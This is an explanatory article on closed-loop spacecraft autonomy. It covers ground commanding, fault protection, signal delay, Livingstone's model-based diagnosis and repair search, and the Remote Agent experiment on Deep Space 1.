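# Model-based reasoning engines and closed-loop autonomy in spacecraft

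## What closed-loop autonomy is and why spacecraft need it

Spacecraft autonomy is a spacecraft's ability to pursue its mission's goals without outside control. Most spacecraft have a little autonomy. They hold their orientation, regulate their temperature and enter a protected state when something goes wrong, but people on Earth decide nearly everything else in advance, including when to turn, which instrument to switch on and how long to run it. Since the 1990s, a smaller number have carried software that makes some of those decisions. The software reads the craft's sensors, works out the craft's condition, chooses the next activity and checks the result. Engineers call this closed-loop control because each action depends on what the software has just observed, with no person in between.

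Some of this software contains a model-based reasoning engine, a program that draws conclusions from a description of how the craft's parts behave. In the older approach, which is still common, engineers write a rule by hand for each situation they foresee. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) did much of the early work on the model-based approach.

### Commanding from the ground

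A spacecraft ordinarily runs a command sequence, which is a list of commands that people on the ground prepare. The commands run at set times or in a set order. NASA's Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012, works this way. For *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (2016), Gaines, Doran and colleagues followed the rover's operations team day by day through three science campaigns.

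Each Martian morning the team sends the rover its commands for that sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes). The rover carries them out and returns data through orbiters in three to five further contacts. Only data that reach Earth before the next planning shift can affect the next plan. When the clocks of the two planets are badly out of step, the data arrive too late in the Earth day, and the team has to plan without them. It then rules out anything that would make those data less useful, such as driving away from the rocks in the latest pictures. The mission calls these restricted sols. They limit the rover most after a drive, because the team hasn't yet seen where it stopped and so can't pick a rock to examine or plot the next stretch. At an outcrop called Pahrump Hills, the rover achieved little on 5 of the campaign's 19 sols for this reason.

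Rover plans also include idle time. Durations and temperatures on Mars are hard to predict, so planners overestimate and add margin (JPL, 2022). They then reserve a "cleanup" period in case an activity overruns the margin. If everything goes as predicted, the rover sits idle through both, because a fixed sequence cannot start the next activity early. Gaines and colleagues estimated that the leftover energy and idle waking time would have supported another 72 hours of work at Pahrump Hills, and 62 and 70 hours in the other two campaigns, or between two and a half and four hours per sol. These estimates measure the time available for more work, not the discoveries lost. Some of the idle time existed because scientists had to see an image before choosing a target, which better scheduling would not change. The study also excluded drilling campaigns.

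Engineers write command sequences assuming the spacecraft is healthy. To handle faults, the craft carries fault protection, also called fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), which is onboard software that detects faults and applies prepared responses. It typically compares readings with limits. Crossing one limit may only trigger a switch to a backup unit, while crossing a more serious one puts the craft into safe mode. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) defines safe mode as a state in which inessential equipment is off and the craft's orientation keeps it powered, thermally stable and able to receive commands. The craft then waits in safe mode for people to find out what happened.

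Pujari and colleagues fitted curves to data on 240 safe-mode events from 21 interplanetary spacecraft and found a mean of 245 days between events and about 56 hours to recover from one. In simulations of a proposed six-year Mars orbiter, only three runs in a thousand lost more than about 82 days in total, so safe mode is tolerable for most missions. It matters much more when it interrupts a critical event. NASA's Juno orbiter entered safe mode an hour before its 71st close pass of Jupiter, in April 2025, and again 45 minutes after it. The software worked as designed, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, and the instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby.

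A spacecraft can also enter safe mode when nothing on it is broken. The Planetary Society's *Cassini went into safe mode, but everything is OK* recounts how a cosmic ray tripped one of the Saturn orbiter's power switches after it flew past the moon Iapetus. Safe mode cancelled every remaining sequence on board, 21 minutes after Cassini had finished saving its best data. *Kepler spacecraft recovered from safe mode* (2011) reports that engineers recovering the space telescope in early 2011 were looking for the cause of corrupt data from a star tracker, the camera a spacecraft uses to determine which way it is pointing. A limit check responds to a reading but cannot test whether the reading is correct.

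### The arithmetic of delay

The speed of light limits how quickly people on the ground can respond to a spacecraft. On 17 May 1999, Deep Space 1, a NASA craft built to test new technology, handed control to an experimental program called Remote Agent. The spacecraft was then 120 million kilometres from Earth, according to Rayman (1999), *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*. Radio travels 299,792 kilometres in a second, so a signal took 400 seconds, or 6.7 minutes, to reach Earth. A report to Earth and an immediate answer took more than 13 minutes. The other rows below use the same calculation with rounded distances.

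| Spacecraft at | Distance from Earth | One way | Report and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1, 17 May 1999 | 120 million km | 6.7 minutes | 13.3 minutes |
| Mars, at its nearest | about 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars, at its farthest | about 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Neptune | about 4.5 billion km | 4.2 hours | 8.3 hours |

Light time is often a smaller part of the delay than the wait for a contact, because deep-space missions share a limited set of large antennas. For a craft cruising to Mars, Pujari and colleagues assumed one four-hour contact every three days, so a fault just after one contact could go unnoticed for most of the three days until the next. Planets and the Sun can also interrupt contact. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of Cassini, which would have to brake into orbit around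 Saturn without human help because the planet would block its radio. The Sun comes between Earth and Mars roughly every two years. Curiosity's planners set aside 20 sols of minimal activity for the conjunction of April 2013, according to Spaceflight101's *MSL Science Planning & Operations*. A later conjunction split one of the three campaigns that Gaines and colleagues studied, with 29 sols between the halves.

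Ground teams also need time to plan, which can take much longer than sending a signal. Part-way through the Deep Space 1 experiment, when the signal time was 13 minutes, the schedule had to change and the onboard software produced a new plan. Pandu Nayak, a manager of the software's development, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that the ground team would have needed days to write one.

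Casasco (2026), in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, gives a test that applies well beyond the European Space Agency: a spacecraft needs autonomy when control through the ground takes longer than the situation allows. A spacecraft braking into orbit needs it because the chance passes within the hour. A rover parked in front of a rock can wait for instructions because the rock will still be there tomorrow, so the argument for autonomy on a rover is mostly about how much work it gets done in its lifetime. The two arguments often appear together in the literature, but the argument based on delay is much harder to dispute.

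Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planetary Exploration 3.0* that long delays, low data rates and gaps in contact make it increasingly infeasible to command a highly adaptable spacecraft from the ground in the outer Solar System. Their paper is a roadmap for building such spacecraft, so it is not a neutral assessment. But a signal takes more than eight hours to travel to Neptune and back, so controllers on the ground can do very little during a fast flyby.

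### Six functions and one heater

Closed-loop control of a whole spacecraft involves sensing, estimating the state, planning, executing, diagnosing and recovering. A small mishap can involve all of these functions. Suppose a spacecraft is scheduled to fire its engine at two o'clock, and its fuel line must be warmer than 10 °C by then.

Sensing supplies raw readings, in this example from a thermometer on the fuel line and a current meter on the heater's circuit. State estimation uses them to infer the spacecraft's condition, here that the line is at 4 °C, the heater is off and nothing is broken. This is a separate step because the readings are few and can be wrong. Designers fit as few sensors as they can because each one adds weight, and Muscettola and colleagues note that sensors are often less reliable than the equipment they monitor.

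The planner is software that turns goals and constraints into a schedule of activities. It schedules an hour of heating from one o'clock and keeps an instrument that uses a lot of power off during that hour. The executive is software that carries out a plan and checks that each step worked. At one o'clock it sends the command to start heating and checks for a rise in current, but the current doesn't rise.

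The next step is diagnosis. The command may have been lost, the switch may be stuck open, or the heating element may have burned out. It is also possible that the heater is working and the current meter has failed. Rayman compared this last case to a warning light in a car, which can mean trouble in the engine or in the light itself. The thermometer helps to settle the question. If the line were warmer ten minutes later, the meter would probably be at fault, but in this case the line stays cold.

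The executive first tries the simplest remedy, repeating the command in case the message was lost. When that fails, it turns on a backup heater. The backup is weaker and needs an hour and a half, so the engine can no longer fire at two o'clock. If the trajectory allows a delay, the planner moves the firing to a quarter to three. This is replanning, which means making a new plan on board because events have departed from the old one. The software then reads the thermometer again, and the cycle repeats.

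If the spacecraft had been as far from Earth as Mars gets and had relied on ground controllers, signal travel alone would have taken 44 of the 60 minutes before the planned firing.

### Sequences, rules and models

On the same afternoon, a timed sequence would have issued the heater command at one o'clock and the engine command at two, whatever happened in between. Such a sequence is automatic but open-loop, because no observation affects the next command.

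A simple rule can close a narrow loop. For example, "If the fuel line is below 5 °C for three readings in a row, switch on the backup heater" is quick to run and easy to test. But if the low readings come from a failed thermometer, the rule heats a line that may already be warm. An engineer can add a condition that checks the ammeter, and another for when the ammeter fails too. Each added condition depends on someone having thought of that case before launch.

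The number of possible fault combinations grows quickly. Take a propulsion system with 20 valves, each of which can stick open or stick closed. It has 40 possible single faults, which a team can write up one by one, but 760 possible pairs and 9,120 possible triples. If each valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, the system has 4²⁰ configurations, about 1.1 trillion, which is far too many to write up. Designers of conventional flight software assume one fault at a time, or ignore some of the sensors or the interactions between subsystems, and Muscettola and colleagues blame these shortcuts for software that is brittle or grossly inefficient. They were promoting an alternative, and they don't mention that the shortcuts have lasted because single faults are the most likely and safe mode can handle much of the rest. The shortcuts fail when several faults occur together and there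 is no time to wait for help.

A model describes what each component does, healthy or broken, and the spacecraft's software works out the consequences in flight. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) gives the example of a valve driver, the electronics that pass commands to a valve. The driver has four modes, or discrete conditions: on, off, resettable and failed. It passes along an "open" command when it is on and outputs nothing when it is off. A reset returns a resettable driver to on, a failed driver stays failed, and a working one may fail at any moment. That is nearly the whole description, which doesn't mention fuel lines, engines or any particular emergency.

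Engineers write the description of each type of component once. A craft with 20 valve drivers needs 20 copies of one description and a list of how they are wired, so the work of description grows roughly in step with the hardware. The reasoning engine still has to search during the flight for combinations of modes that would explain the readings, which takes time. According to Muscettola and colleagues, the conventional wisdom in artificial intelligence since the late 1980s had been to keep deduction out of the path between sensing and acting, because even simple-looking problems of this kind can take impossibly long to solve. Livingstone, the diagnostic engine in Remote Agent, was a bet that the problems on a real spacecraft are mostly easier than that. Reusing a description also carries a risk, since a mistake in the valve-driver description applies to all 20 drivers.

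### Closing part of the loop

Few spacecraft need software for all six functions, and a mission can close the loop for one of them while people or older software handle the rest. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues) distinguishes functional-level autonomy, which works inside one subsystem, from system-level autonomy, which reasons across several. Functional-level autonomy has a long record. Deep Space 1 navigated using its own pictures of asteroids, DART steered itself into an asteroid, and a series of Mars rovers landed without help from Earth, and none of these tasks required software that could diagnose the cause of a heater failure.

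Scheduling can also work on its own. *Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, 2025) describes the flight and ground system that includes the planner on NASA's Perseverance rover. The planner adjusts the rover's activities during the sol, which directly addresses the problem of unused margin. Fault protection and the team on Earth still diagnose faulty components.

The techniques vary as much as the functions. Casasco insists that autonomy is not the same as artificial intelligence or machine learning, and most guidance software still relies on explicit mathematical models whose stability engineers can prove. As far as Agia and colleagues knew, by 2024 no spacecraft in deep space had run itself from end to end for an extended part of its mission in a complicated environment.

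## How a model-based engine works out what has failed

Livingstone handles diagnosis and recovery in the loop. In Williams and Nayak's design, the executive breaks the planner's schedule into goals, such as having the main engine produce thrust, and Livingstone looks for a way to meet each goal with the hardware that still works. It does this in two steps, both using a single model of the spacecraft. Mode identification infers the current mode of every component from the commands sent and the sensor readings. Mode reconfiguration then uses those modes to find commands that would meet the goal.

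### Diagnosis by contradiction

Livingstone builds on consistency-based diagnosis, a theory researchers first tried on faulty circuits. De Kleer and Williams set out one version in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987), and the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published another that year. A program predicts how a device should behave if all its parts work. When a measurement disagrees with the prediction, at least one of the parts the prediction depends on must be broken. A diagnosis is a set of parts that, if assumed broken, removes every disagreement.

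De Kleer and Williams used a circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders. With the inputs they chose, both outputs should be 12, but the first reads 10. The prediction for the first output depends on the first adder and the first two multipliers, so those three parts can't all be working. De Kleer and Williams call such a set a conflict. The second output reads 12, as predicted, but it also produces a conflict. If the first adder and the first multiplier work, a first output of 10 means that the second multiplier is putting out 4 instead of 6. The second output should then also be 10, provided the second adder and the third multiplier work. It reads 12, so the two adders and the first and third multipliers can't all be working.

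Every diagnosis has to include at least one part from each conflict. The five parts can each be working or broken, which gives 32 combinations, but only four are minimal diagnoses. The first adder may have failed alone, or the first multiplier alone, or the second multiplier together with either the second adder or the third multiplier. All larger sets that contain one of these four also fit the readings, so the program doesn't need to list them.

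Such a program doesn't need a description of how an adder breaks, because it counts any departure from correct behaviour as a fault. This helps with unforeseen failures but much less with recovery, since a program that places no limits on how a broken part behaves can't predict what the device will do next. De Kleer and Williams also assumed that no part's behaviour depended on the passage of time, whereas a spacecraft's valves open and close on command. Livingstone therefore adds failure modes, each with its own behaviour, and transitions between modes.

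### Valves and sensors as transition systems

In an invented example, a small thruster burns a single propellant, which flows from a pressurised tank through two valves in series, A and B. A flow sensor sits just after valve B. The executive commands both valves open, but the sensor reads zero.

Livingstone represents each component as a transition system, which consists of variables with a finite list of possible values, the combinations of values that are physically possible, and the transitions between those combinations. A valve in the example can be open, closed or stuck closed, and each of these modes has constraints. An open valve passes on whatever flow reaches it, and a closed or stuck-closed valve passes none. The sensor has two modes. When it works, its reading matches the flow, and when it has failed at zero, it reads zero regardless of the flow.

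Every component has one nominal transition, which describes correct behaviour, and at least one failure transition. Under the nominal transition, a closed valve opens when it receives an "open" command, and a valve that receives no command stays as it is. The valve's failure transition takes it from any mode to stuck closed. If a component can recover from a failure, the nominal transition also covers the repair, as when a reset command returns a valve driver to service.

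Shared variables represent the pipes and wires, so the flow out of valve A is the flow into valve B. All components transition at the same time, each taking either its nominal transition or a failure transition. As the University of Washington's *Mode identification via Consistency-based diagnosis* summarises it, a component is either in its last commanded mode or in one of its failure modes.

The model consists entirely of true-or-false statements, such as "valve A is open" or "the flow is zero". Williams and Nayak chose this restriction for speed, because they knew of no richer logic that a program could search fast enough. Engineers therefore have to divide continuous quantities into a few ranges, such as too low, nominal and too high. Williams and Nayak argue that this coarseness also prevents false alarms. An engine whose model distinguishes only zero flow from some flow will not report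 a fault when the flow is 3% below its design value.

### Weighing the explanations

Three single faults would explain the zero reading: valve A stuck closed, valve B stuck closed, or a sensor that has failed at zero. To rank them, Livingstone uses Bayes' rule, which in the form given in University of Washington's *Statistically Optimal Configuration Management* is:

p(s | o) ∝ p(o | s) × p(s)

Here s is a possible state of the system and o is the sensor reading. The last factor, p(s), is the prior, the probability of the state before the reading is known. The middle factor is 1 if s entails o, meaning the model allows no other reading in that state, and 0 if s contradicts o. Williams and Nayak attach the probabilities to transitions instead of states, which is equivalent once the previous state is fixed.

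Suppose each valve has a prior probability of 0.001 of being stuck closed, and the sensor has a prior probability of 0.003 of having failed at zero. Each of these faults guarantees a reading of zero, so each keeps its full prior. A healthy system could not produce that reading, so its probability falls to zero. Dividing each fault's prior by their total of 0.005 gives the probabilities in the third column.

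| Explanation | Prior | After zero flow | After no thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | about 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| Valve A stuck closed | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Valve B stuck closed | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sensor failed at zero | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0 |

An accelerometer then shows that the craft is not speeding up. If the accelerometer and thruster are both healthy, this contradicts the previously most likely explanation, that only the flow sensor had failed, because fuel would then be reaching the thruster and producing thrust. That leaves the two valve faults, each with a probability of 0.5. The table omits double faults, which would account for about 0.1% of the total probability after the first reading and 0.35% after the second.

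Some states neither entail nor contradict a reading. If engineers give each valve an "unknown fault" mode that puts no constraints on the valve's behavior, a valve in that mode might block the fuel or let it through, so a reading of zero is possible but not certain. Williams and Nayak say only that p(o | s) is then less than 1 and that estimating it needs more research. The University of Washington lecture slide has a question mark where the value would be.

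Livingstone's search avoids the problem by ranking states on their priors alone and discarding those that contradict the readings. In effect, it treats a reading that a state merely allows as if the state guaranteed it, which favours vague explanations. If the unknown fault had a prior of 0.0005 for each valve, the search would give the two unknown faults a combined probability of one in six after the zero reading. If the sensor can read zero, low or normal, and a valve with an unknown fault makes each equally likely, the correct probability is one in sixteen. A low prior for the unknown fault reduces this error, and in their circuit tests Williams and Nayak gave it a much lower probability than the specific faults.

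### Searching without listing every combination

A program could test every combination of modes for three components, but a whole spacecraft has too many combinations. Livingstone therefore uses conflict-directed best-first search. It tests candidate explanations one at a time, starting with the most probable, and uses each rejected candidate to determine which others to skip.

In the thruster example, the search begins with the most likely candidate, that everything works. If valves A and B are both open, fuel flows, and a working sensor must read more than zero. The actual reading contradicts this. Because the program records the assumptions behind each conclusion, it can trace the contradiction to three of them: A is open, B is open and the sensor works. These three form a conflict, and the search then creates only candidates that change at least one of them. It adds the sensor fault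 and the two valve faults to the list, tests them in order of probability, and finds that all three fit.

The missing thrust produces a second conflict. Assuming the thruster and the accelerometer are healthy, valves A and B can't both be open. This conflict has only two members, so it excludes more candidates than the first conflict, including the candidate in which only the sensor has failed.

The same thruster might be on a craft with 77 other components, each either working or broken. The test that rejected "everything works" also rejects every other explanation in which the valves are open and the flow sensor is healthy, such as "everything works except the star tracker". There are 2⁷⁷ such explanations in all, or about 1.5 × 10²³, and the program can reject them without generating each one.

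Williams and Nayak tested the method on Newmaap, a simulated spacecraft that JPL engineers scaled down from Cassini. Its model had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10⁴³ combinations. In seven failure scenarios, mode identification tested 4 to 16 candidates and took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. The full system, with its planner and executive, steered the simulated craft into orbit around Saturn within a one-hour window despite at least half a dozen failures, some of them unplanned bugs in the simulator.

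They also ran mode identification on ten standard test circuits, the largest with 3,512 components. The average number of candidates tested was at most 140 for every circuit, although the slowest circuit took nearly two minutes on an older machine. These results support the assumption that most real diagnostic problems are easier than the worst case. But the worst case is still possible, and seven scenarios are a small sample of the failures that could occur near Saturn.

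Newmaap also had too few sensors to settle every diagnosis. Two explanations remained in six of the seven scenarios, and three remained in the other. A tie like the one between valves A and B is therefore normal, and the recovery has to allow for it.

### Choosing a repair

Mode reconfiguration picks the cheapest configuration that entails the goal. With s for the current state and c for a configuration the craft could move to, the rule is:

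choose the c with the lowest cost(s, c), such that c entails the goal

The cost reflects resources such as power. When several states are still possible, the commands have to achieve the goal in all of them.

Suppose the thruster has a bypass around valve A alone, at a cost of 1, and a backup branch around both valves, at a cost of 2. Doing nothing has a cost of 0 but gives no thrust. The bypass gives thrust only if valve A is the one that stuck. The backup branch gives thrust whichever valve stuck, so Livingstone opens it without needing to identify the failed valve. A program that required a unique diagnosis first would delay the recovery for no benefit.

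Cassini's main engine system, which Williams and Nayak use as their example, offered more choices. It had two engines, fed from the tanks through latch valves, which can open and close repeatedly, and pyro valves, which can change position only once. If the left engine overheats, the best repair is to fire the two pyro valves that lead to the right engine and open the remaining latch valves. Other combinations would also produce thrust, but they would fire more pyro valves, and each firing takes more power and can't be undone. The University of Washington's *Exploiting Safety* sets a stricter rule that software may take only reversible actions, except to repair a component. Under that rule, firing a pyro valve calls for careful deliberation, possibly by a person.

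The engine searches for a repair much as it searches for a fault, but with commands instead of failures and cost instead of probability. *Model-based reconfiguration* had already extended Reiter's theory to recovery, treating it as closely analogous to diagnosis so that the same algorithms could serve both. In the Newmaap scenarios, choosing a repair took 1.6 to 6.1 seconds.

Livingstone keeps this fast by searching only for commands that meet the goal in the next state. Opening a valve whose driver is off takes two steps, turning on the driver and then opening the valve, so the executive has to supply those goals one after the other.

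### What the model leaves out

Suppose the fuel line has split between valve B and the flow sensor, but the engineers who wrote the model never gave the pipe a failure mode. The sensor reads zero and there is no thrust, as before. Livingstone would diagnose a valve stuck closed and open the backup branch. If that branch joined the line above the split, it would pour more fuel into space. An unknown-fault mode on the valves would not help, because engineers still have to decide which parts can fail in the model, and here they did not include the pipe.

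Other gaps come from the kind of model Livingstone uses. In *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, Hayden, Sweet and Shulman list the gaps they met or identified when NASA put the second version of the software on a satellite. They left the satellite's attitude control, its power system and one instrument's cooler out of their model because these vary continuously. Separate monitoring software can convert a continuous quantity into a few discrete values, but that becomes cumbersome when much of the behaviour is continuous.

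The software also could not represent a component that changes mode without a command, such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high or a loose wire that makes contact again. It could not link one failure to another that it causes, as when a broken regulator lets through a surge that blows a relief valve downstream. Hayden and colleagues add that the software must start from a correct description of the craft's state, or it will report faults that do not exist. It ranks explanations by how likely they are and does not account for how dangerous they would be or how soon someone has to act.

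Another weak point is that the priors are hard to estimate, because spacecraft parts are often unique or are going somewhere no such part has been. If the flow sensor's prior were 0.0003 instead of 0.003, the probability of a sensor fault after the zero reading would fall from 0.6 to 0.13, and a valve fault would become the leading explanation. *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking* (Kurien and Nayak, 2000) argues that rough figures are enough, because components work far more often than they fail, and engineers can usually say which failures are more plausible than others even when they can't give probabilities.

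That argument is persuasive when more evidence is coming. Once the accelerometer shows no thrust, the sensor's prior no longer affects the result. The argument is less persuasive when the software has to act on the first reading. The arithmetic also treats failures as independent. Valves from one contaminated batch could all stick at once far more often than one time in a million, and a backup valve from the same batch might stick too.

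### Committing to one history

The version of Livingstone that flew on Deep Space 1 tracked a single hypothesis, according to NASA Tech Briefs (2007), although the 1996 algorithm allowed for several. In the thruster example, software that kept only the leading explanation would have chosen the sensor fault after the first reading and recorded both valves as open. It would then have needed a new failure to explain the missing thrust, such as an open valve that had just stuck closed. It would still have opened the backup branch, so the error would have done little harm, but it would have recorded two faults instead of one and treated a working sensor as broken.

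Kurien and Nayak describe a case with a larger error. A valve driver controls two valves, and a pump supplies the fluid. The software commands the driver on, but the driver fails. No sensor shows this, so the software keeps the most likely state, in which the driver is on, and discards the true one. Next it commands the valves open. They stay closed because the command never reaches them, and again nothing looks wrong because the pump is off. When the pump starts, there is pressure at its outlet but no flow beyond the valves.

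By this time the software has no good explanation left, because a driver that fails now would not close valves that are already open. The only remaining possibility is that both valves closed by themselves at the same moment. With ten valves, the software would have to conclude that all ten had. Tracking more states only postpones the problem, since Kurien and Nayak show that whatever fraction of the possibilities the software tracks, someone can construct a case in which what actually happened is not among them.

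Livingstone 2 stores enough information about the past to revise an earlier diagnosis. For each component at each time step, a variable records whether the component behaved normally or failed. A history assigns a value to every one of these variables. Each failure has a whole-number rank, which is roughly how many orders of magnitude less likely it is than normal behaviour, and a history's rank is the sum of the ranks of its failures. If every failure in the example has rank 1, the history with a failed driver has rank 1 and the history with two stuck valves has rank 2. Livingstone 2 therefore changes its diagnosis to a failed driver, because the lower rank means that history is more likely.

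At each step the program extends every history it is tracking by assuming that all components behaved normally. It drops any that contradict the new readings and continues with the rest. If none survives, it raises the permitted rank by one and builds new histories, each of which must change at least one choice in every conflict found so far. The pump example has two conflicts. The driver and the first valve can't both have behaved normally, and neither can the driver and the second valve. A driver failure resolves both conflicts because the driver appears in each, just as the faulty first adder explained both outputs of de Kleer and Williams's circuit.

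Livingstone 2 can also revise a diagnosis. If the driver has failed but the software has commanded only the first valve open, it may conclude that the valve is stuck, provided that a stuck valve is more likely than a failed driver. If it later commands the second valve open and there is still no flow, it concludes instead that the driver has failed.

Ranks make this bookkeeping simple, but they lose detail. A single rank-1 history outranks any number of rank-2 histories. Since 0.001 and 0.003 differ by less than a factor of ten, an engineer would probably give the thruster's valve and sensor faults the same rank. Livingstone 2 would then report three explanations as equally likely instead of favouring the sensor. That may be better for choosing a repair, because the backup branch works in all three cases.

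Recording the past with full copies of the Deep Space 1 model would add 13,503 logical clauses per time step. To save memory, Livingstone 2 adds variables only for the components that a command involves. In tests on a model of a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars, this added an average of 36 clauses per step to the initial 2,933. The program also discards old sensor readings, so it may accept a history that contradicts a discarded reading. Kurien and Nayak accept this risk because discarding readings never removes a history that fits, and later readings may expose the false ones.

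In one run of the fuel plant model, a fault became visible at step 27, and the program took 0.19 seconds to find eight histories that explained it. An unrelated fault five steps later took only 0.08 seconds. The program had to diagnose the whole history again, but it could reuse the conflicts it had already found. Search times grew exponentially when the same components failed, recovered and failed again, which is a common kind of fault. When one fault occurred for the fourth time, the program spent 174 seconds generating 2,694 candidates and another 33 seconds rejecting all but eight.

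### Testing a model by simulation

Before a flight, engineers need to know whether the diagnoses are right, but there are too many sequences of commands and faults to test by hand. Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications*, describe Livingstone PathFinder, a tool that automates the testing by connecting the real diagnostic program to a simulated spacecraft. An engineer writes a scenario, such as three commands in a fixed order with one of two faults at any point. Either fault can occur in four places, so this scenario has eight possible runs. PathFinder saves its state at each branch and returns there to try the next possibility, so it doesn't have to start every run from the beginning.

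After each step it compares the diagnosis with the faults it has actually injected. The strictest check requires the most likely explanation to match the simulated craft exactly, while a looser one requires at least one explanation on the list to match. Both produced too many false alarms, because a fault in an unused part often has no visible effect. Lindsey and Pecheur had most success with a check that raises an error only if every explanation on the list includes a fault that the simulator doesn't have. This check can't detect when the engine has missed a fault entirely, because a diagnosis of "nothing is wrong" always passes.

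PathFinder was applied to a 535-component model of the fuel system of the X-34, a rocket plane that NASA cancelled before it flew. Thirty scenarios based on the developers' own tests produced no errors. A broader search through more than 10,000 states, which would take two or three hours at the reported speeds, produced five.

In one of them, a valve that feeds helium into a propellant tank received a command to close but stuck open. The software detected a fault but attributed it to the switch that reports the valve's position. Its top four explanations were all versions of that switch fault, at different times. The fifth was an unknown fault in the valve, and the correct explanation, that the valve was stuck open, was not listed. A spacecraft that acted on the leading diagnosis would have treated the valve as closed while helium kept flowing into the tank. Lindsey and Pecheur had not found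 the cause when they wrote. They suspected badly chosen ranks, a search that stopped too early, or a bug in Livingstone.

PathFinder's simulator was a second copy of Livingstone running the same model. This made it easy to set up, and it isolates errors in the reasoning from errors in the description of the hardware. But Lindsey and Pecheur name inaccurate models as a main source of trouble in such software, and a simulator that shares the model shares its inaccuracies. It could never inject the split fuel line, because the shared model would not contain one. Lindsey and Pecheur were considering more detailed, independent simulators, but these might not be able to save a state and return to it, which PathFinder's search requires.

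## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, 1999

Livingstone first flew in May 1999, as part of Remote Agent on Deep Space 1. The design grew out of the simulated Saturn mission on which Williams and Nayak had tested their engine. *An Autonomous Spacecraft Agent Prototype*, by Pell, Bernard and colleagues, reports that the software was chosen for Deep Space 1 because that demonstration, in October 1995, succeeded.

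Remote Agent was originally meant to be part of the spacecraft's regular flight software. In March 1997 the project switched to software adapted from the Mars Pathfinder lander, and Remote Agent became an experiment that would run for six days at most. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, puts its total cost from prototype to flight at $8 million. The experiment covered the ion engine, which gives weak thrust for long periods, along with the camera, the spacecraft's orientation and some power switches. Conventional flight software ran everything else and carried out Remote Agent's commands.

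### Four parts and what passes between them

Remote Agent consisted of a mission manager, a planner, an executive and Livingstone. The mission manager held a list of goals for a long stretch of the mission. For the flight, the list had only two goals: do an hour of navigation work every day, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. When the executive requested a plan, the mission manager selected the goals for the next few days and passed them to the planner, along with the executive's description of the craft's starting state.

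The planner turned the navigation goal into activities by first getting a list of asteroids to photograph from the spacecraft's navigation software. The planner's model included the constraint that the camera had to point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner added the necessary turns. It got the duration of each turn from the attitude control software, then sent the finished plan to the executive.

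A plan entry might specify only that the camera should take navigation pictures during a certain period. The executive broke this down into individual commands and sent them to the flight software one at a time. Livingstone received a copy of each command, along with sensor readings that small monitoring programs had sorted into ranges. It reported any change in a component's mode to the executive. When something failed, the executive requested a repair from Livingstone.

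The executive and Livingstone ran continuously, but the planner ran only when a plan was needed. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate, using about a quarter of the computing time on the craft's 20 MHz processor. The planner was therefore too slow for emergencies that required a response within seconds or minutes, so the executive and Livingstone had to handle those.

Remote Agent had six settings that let operators choose how much of the system to use. At one setting, the executive ran a list of commands from the ground, much as an ordinary sequencer would. At another, it ran a plan prepared on Earth. Operators sent goals alone only at the highest setting.

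### A plan with room in it

The planner represented the spacecraft as a set of timelines, one for each thing that could change, such as the direction the craft was pointing or the activity of the camera. Each timeline was a sequence of tokens, which were periods during which that thing had a single value, such as "pointing at Earth" or "turning from Earth to an asteroid".

Most planning programs treat actions and steady states as different kinds of object. Muscettola and colleagues dropped the distinction because a spacecraft may have to act to maintain a steady state. For example, its thrusters may fire more often to hold a precise direction than to make a turn.

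The model listed the constraints on each type of token. The ion engine had to be on standby immediately before and after each period of thrust. During thrust, the engine used 2,416 watts and the craft had to point in one fixed direction. For a picture, the camera had to be working, switched on and ready, and the craft had to point at the target throughout.

The planner began with a plan that contained only the starting state and the goals. It looked for a flaw, such as a picture that had no place on the camera's timeline, and fixed it by adding tokens or constraints. After each addition, it worked out the effect on the timing of everything else. If that produced a contradiction, it returned to its most recent choice and tried another option. If it could find no place for a picture, it dropped the picture. When no flaws remained, the plan was complete. The plans for the flight had 15 to 25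 activities, with 50 to 80 tokens and 90 to 134 constraints.

The planner left start times flexible where possible. Suppose the camera must start photographing an asteroid between 14:00 and 14:30, and the craft first needs a 20-minute turn. The turn can begin as late as 14:10. If an earlier activity overruns and the turn begins at 14:05, the executive recalculates the permitted times, and photography can still start between 14:25 and 14:30. Under a fixed sequence, the camera would have started at 14:00, before the turn was complete, and photographed the wrong patch of sky. If the turn could not begin until 14:15, it would end at 14:35, too late for the photography, and the plan would fail.

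The executive could not react faster than it could do this recalculation, so the planner rewrote each finished plan into an equivalent form that needed as little recalculation as possible.

Remote Agent made some decisions only while a plan was running. Nobody could predict exactly how long the ion engine would take to start, so the number of thrust periods needed to reach the required total was uncertain. Muscettola and colleagues had the planner schedule more periods than the craft might need. The executive tracked the thrust so far and skipped the remaining periods once the craft reached the total.

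The plan included planning itself as an activity with its own constraints. The next round of planning could not start until the navigation software had calculated a new orbit from new pictures, so the planner scheduled the pictures, the turns and the calculation before its own next run. The spacecraft kept following the old plan while the planner prepared the new one.

### When a step fails

Remote Agent's executive worked with conditions that had to hold for a period, such as "the camera is on from two o'clock to three". If Livingstone reported during that hour that the camera had turned off, the executive interrupted the tasks that depended on it and tried to restore the condition.

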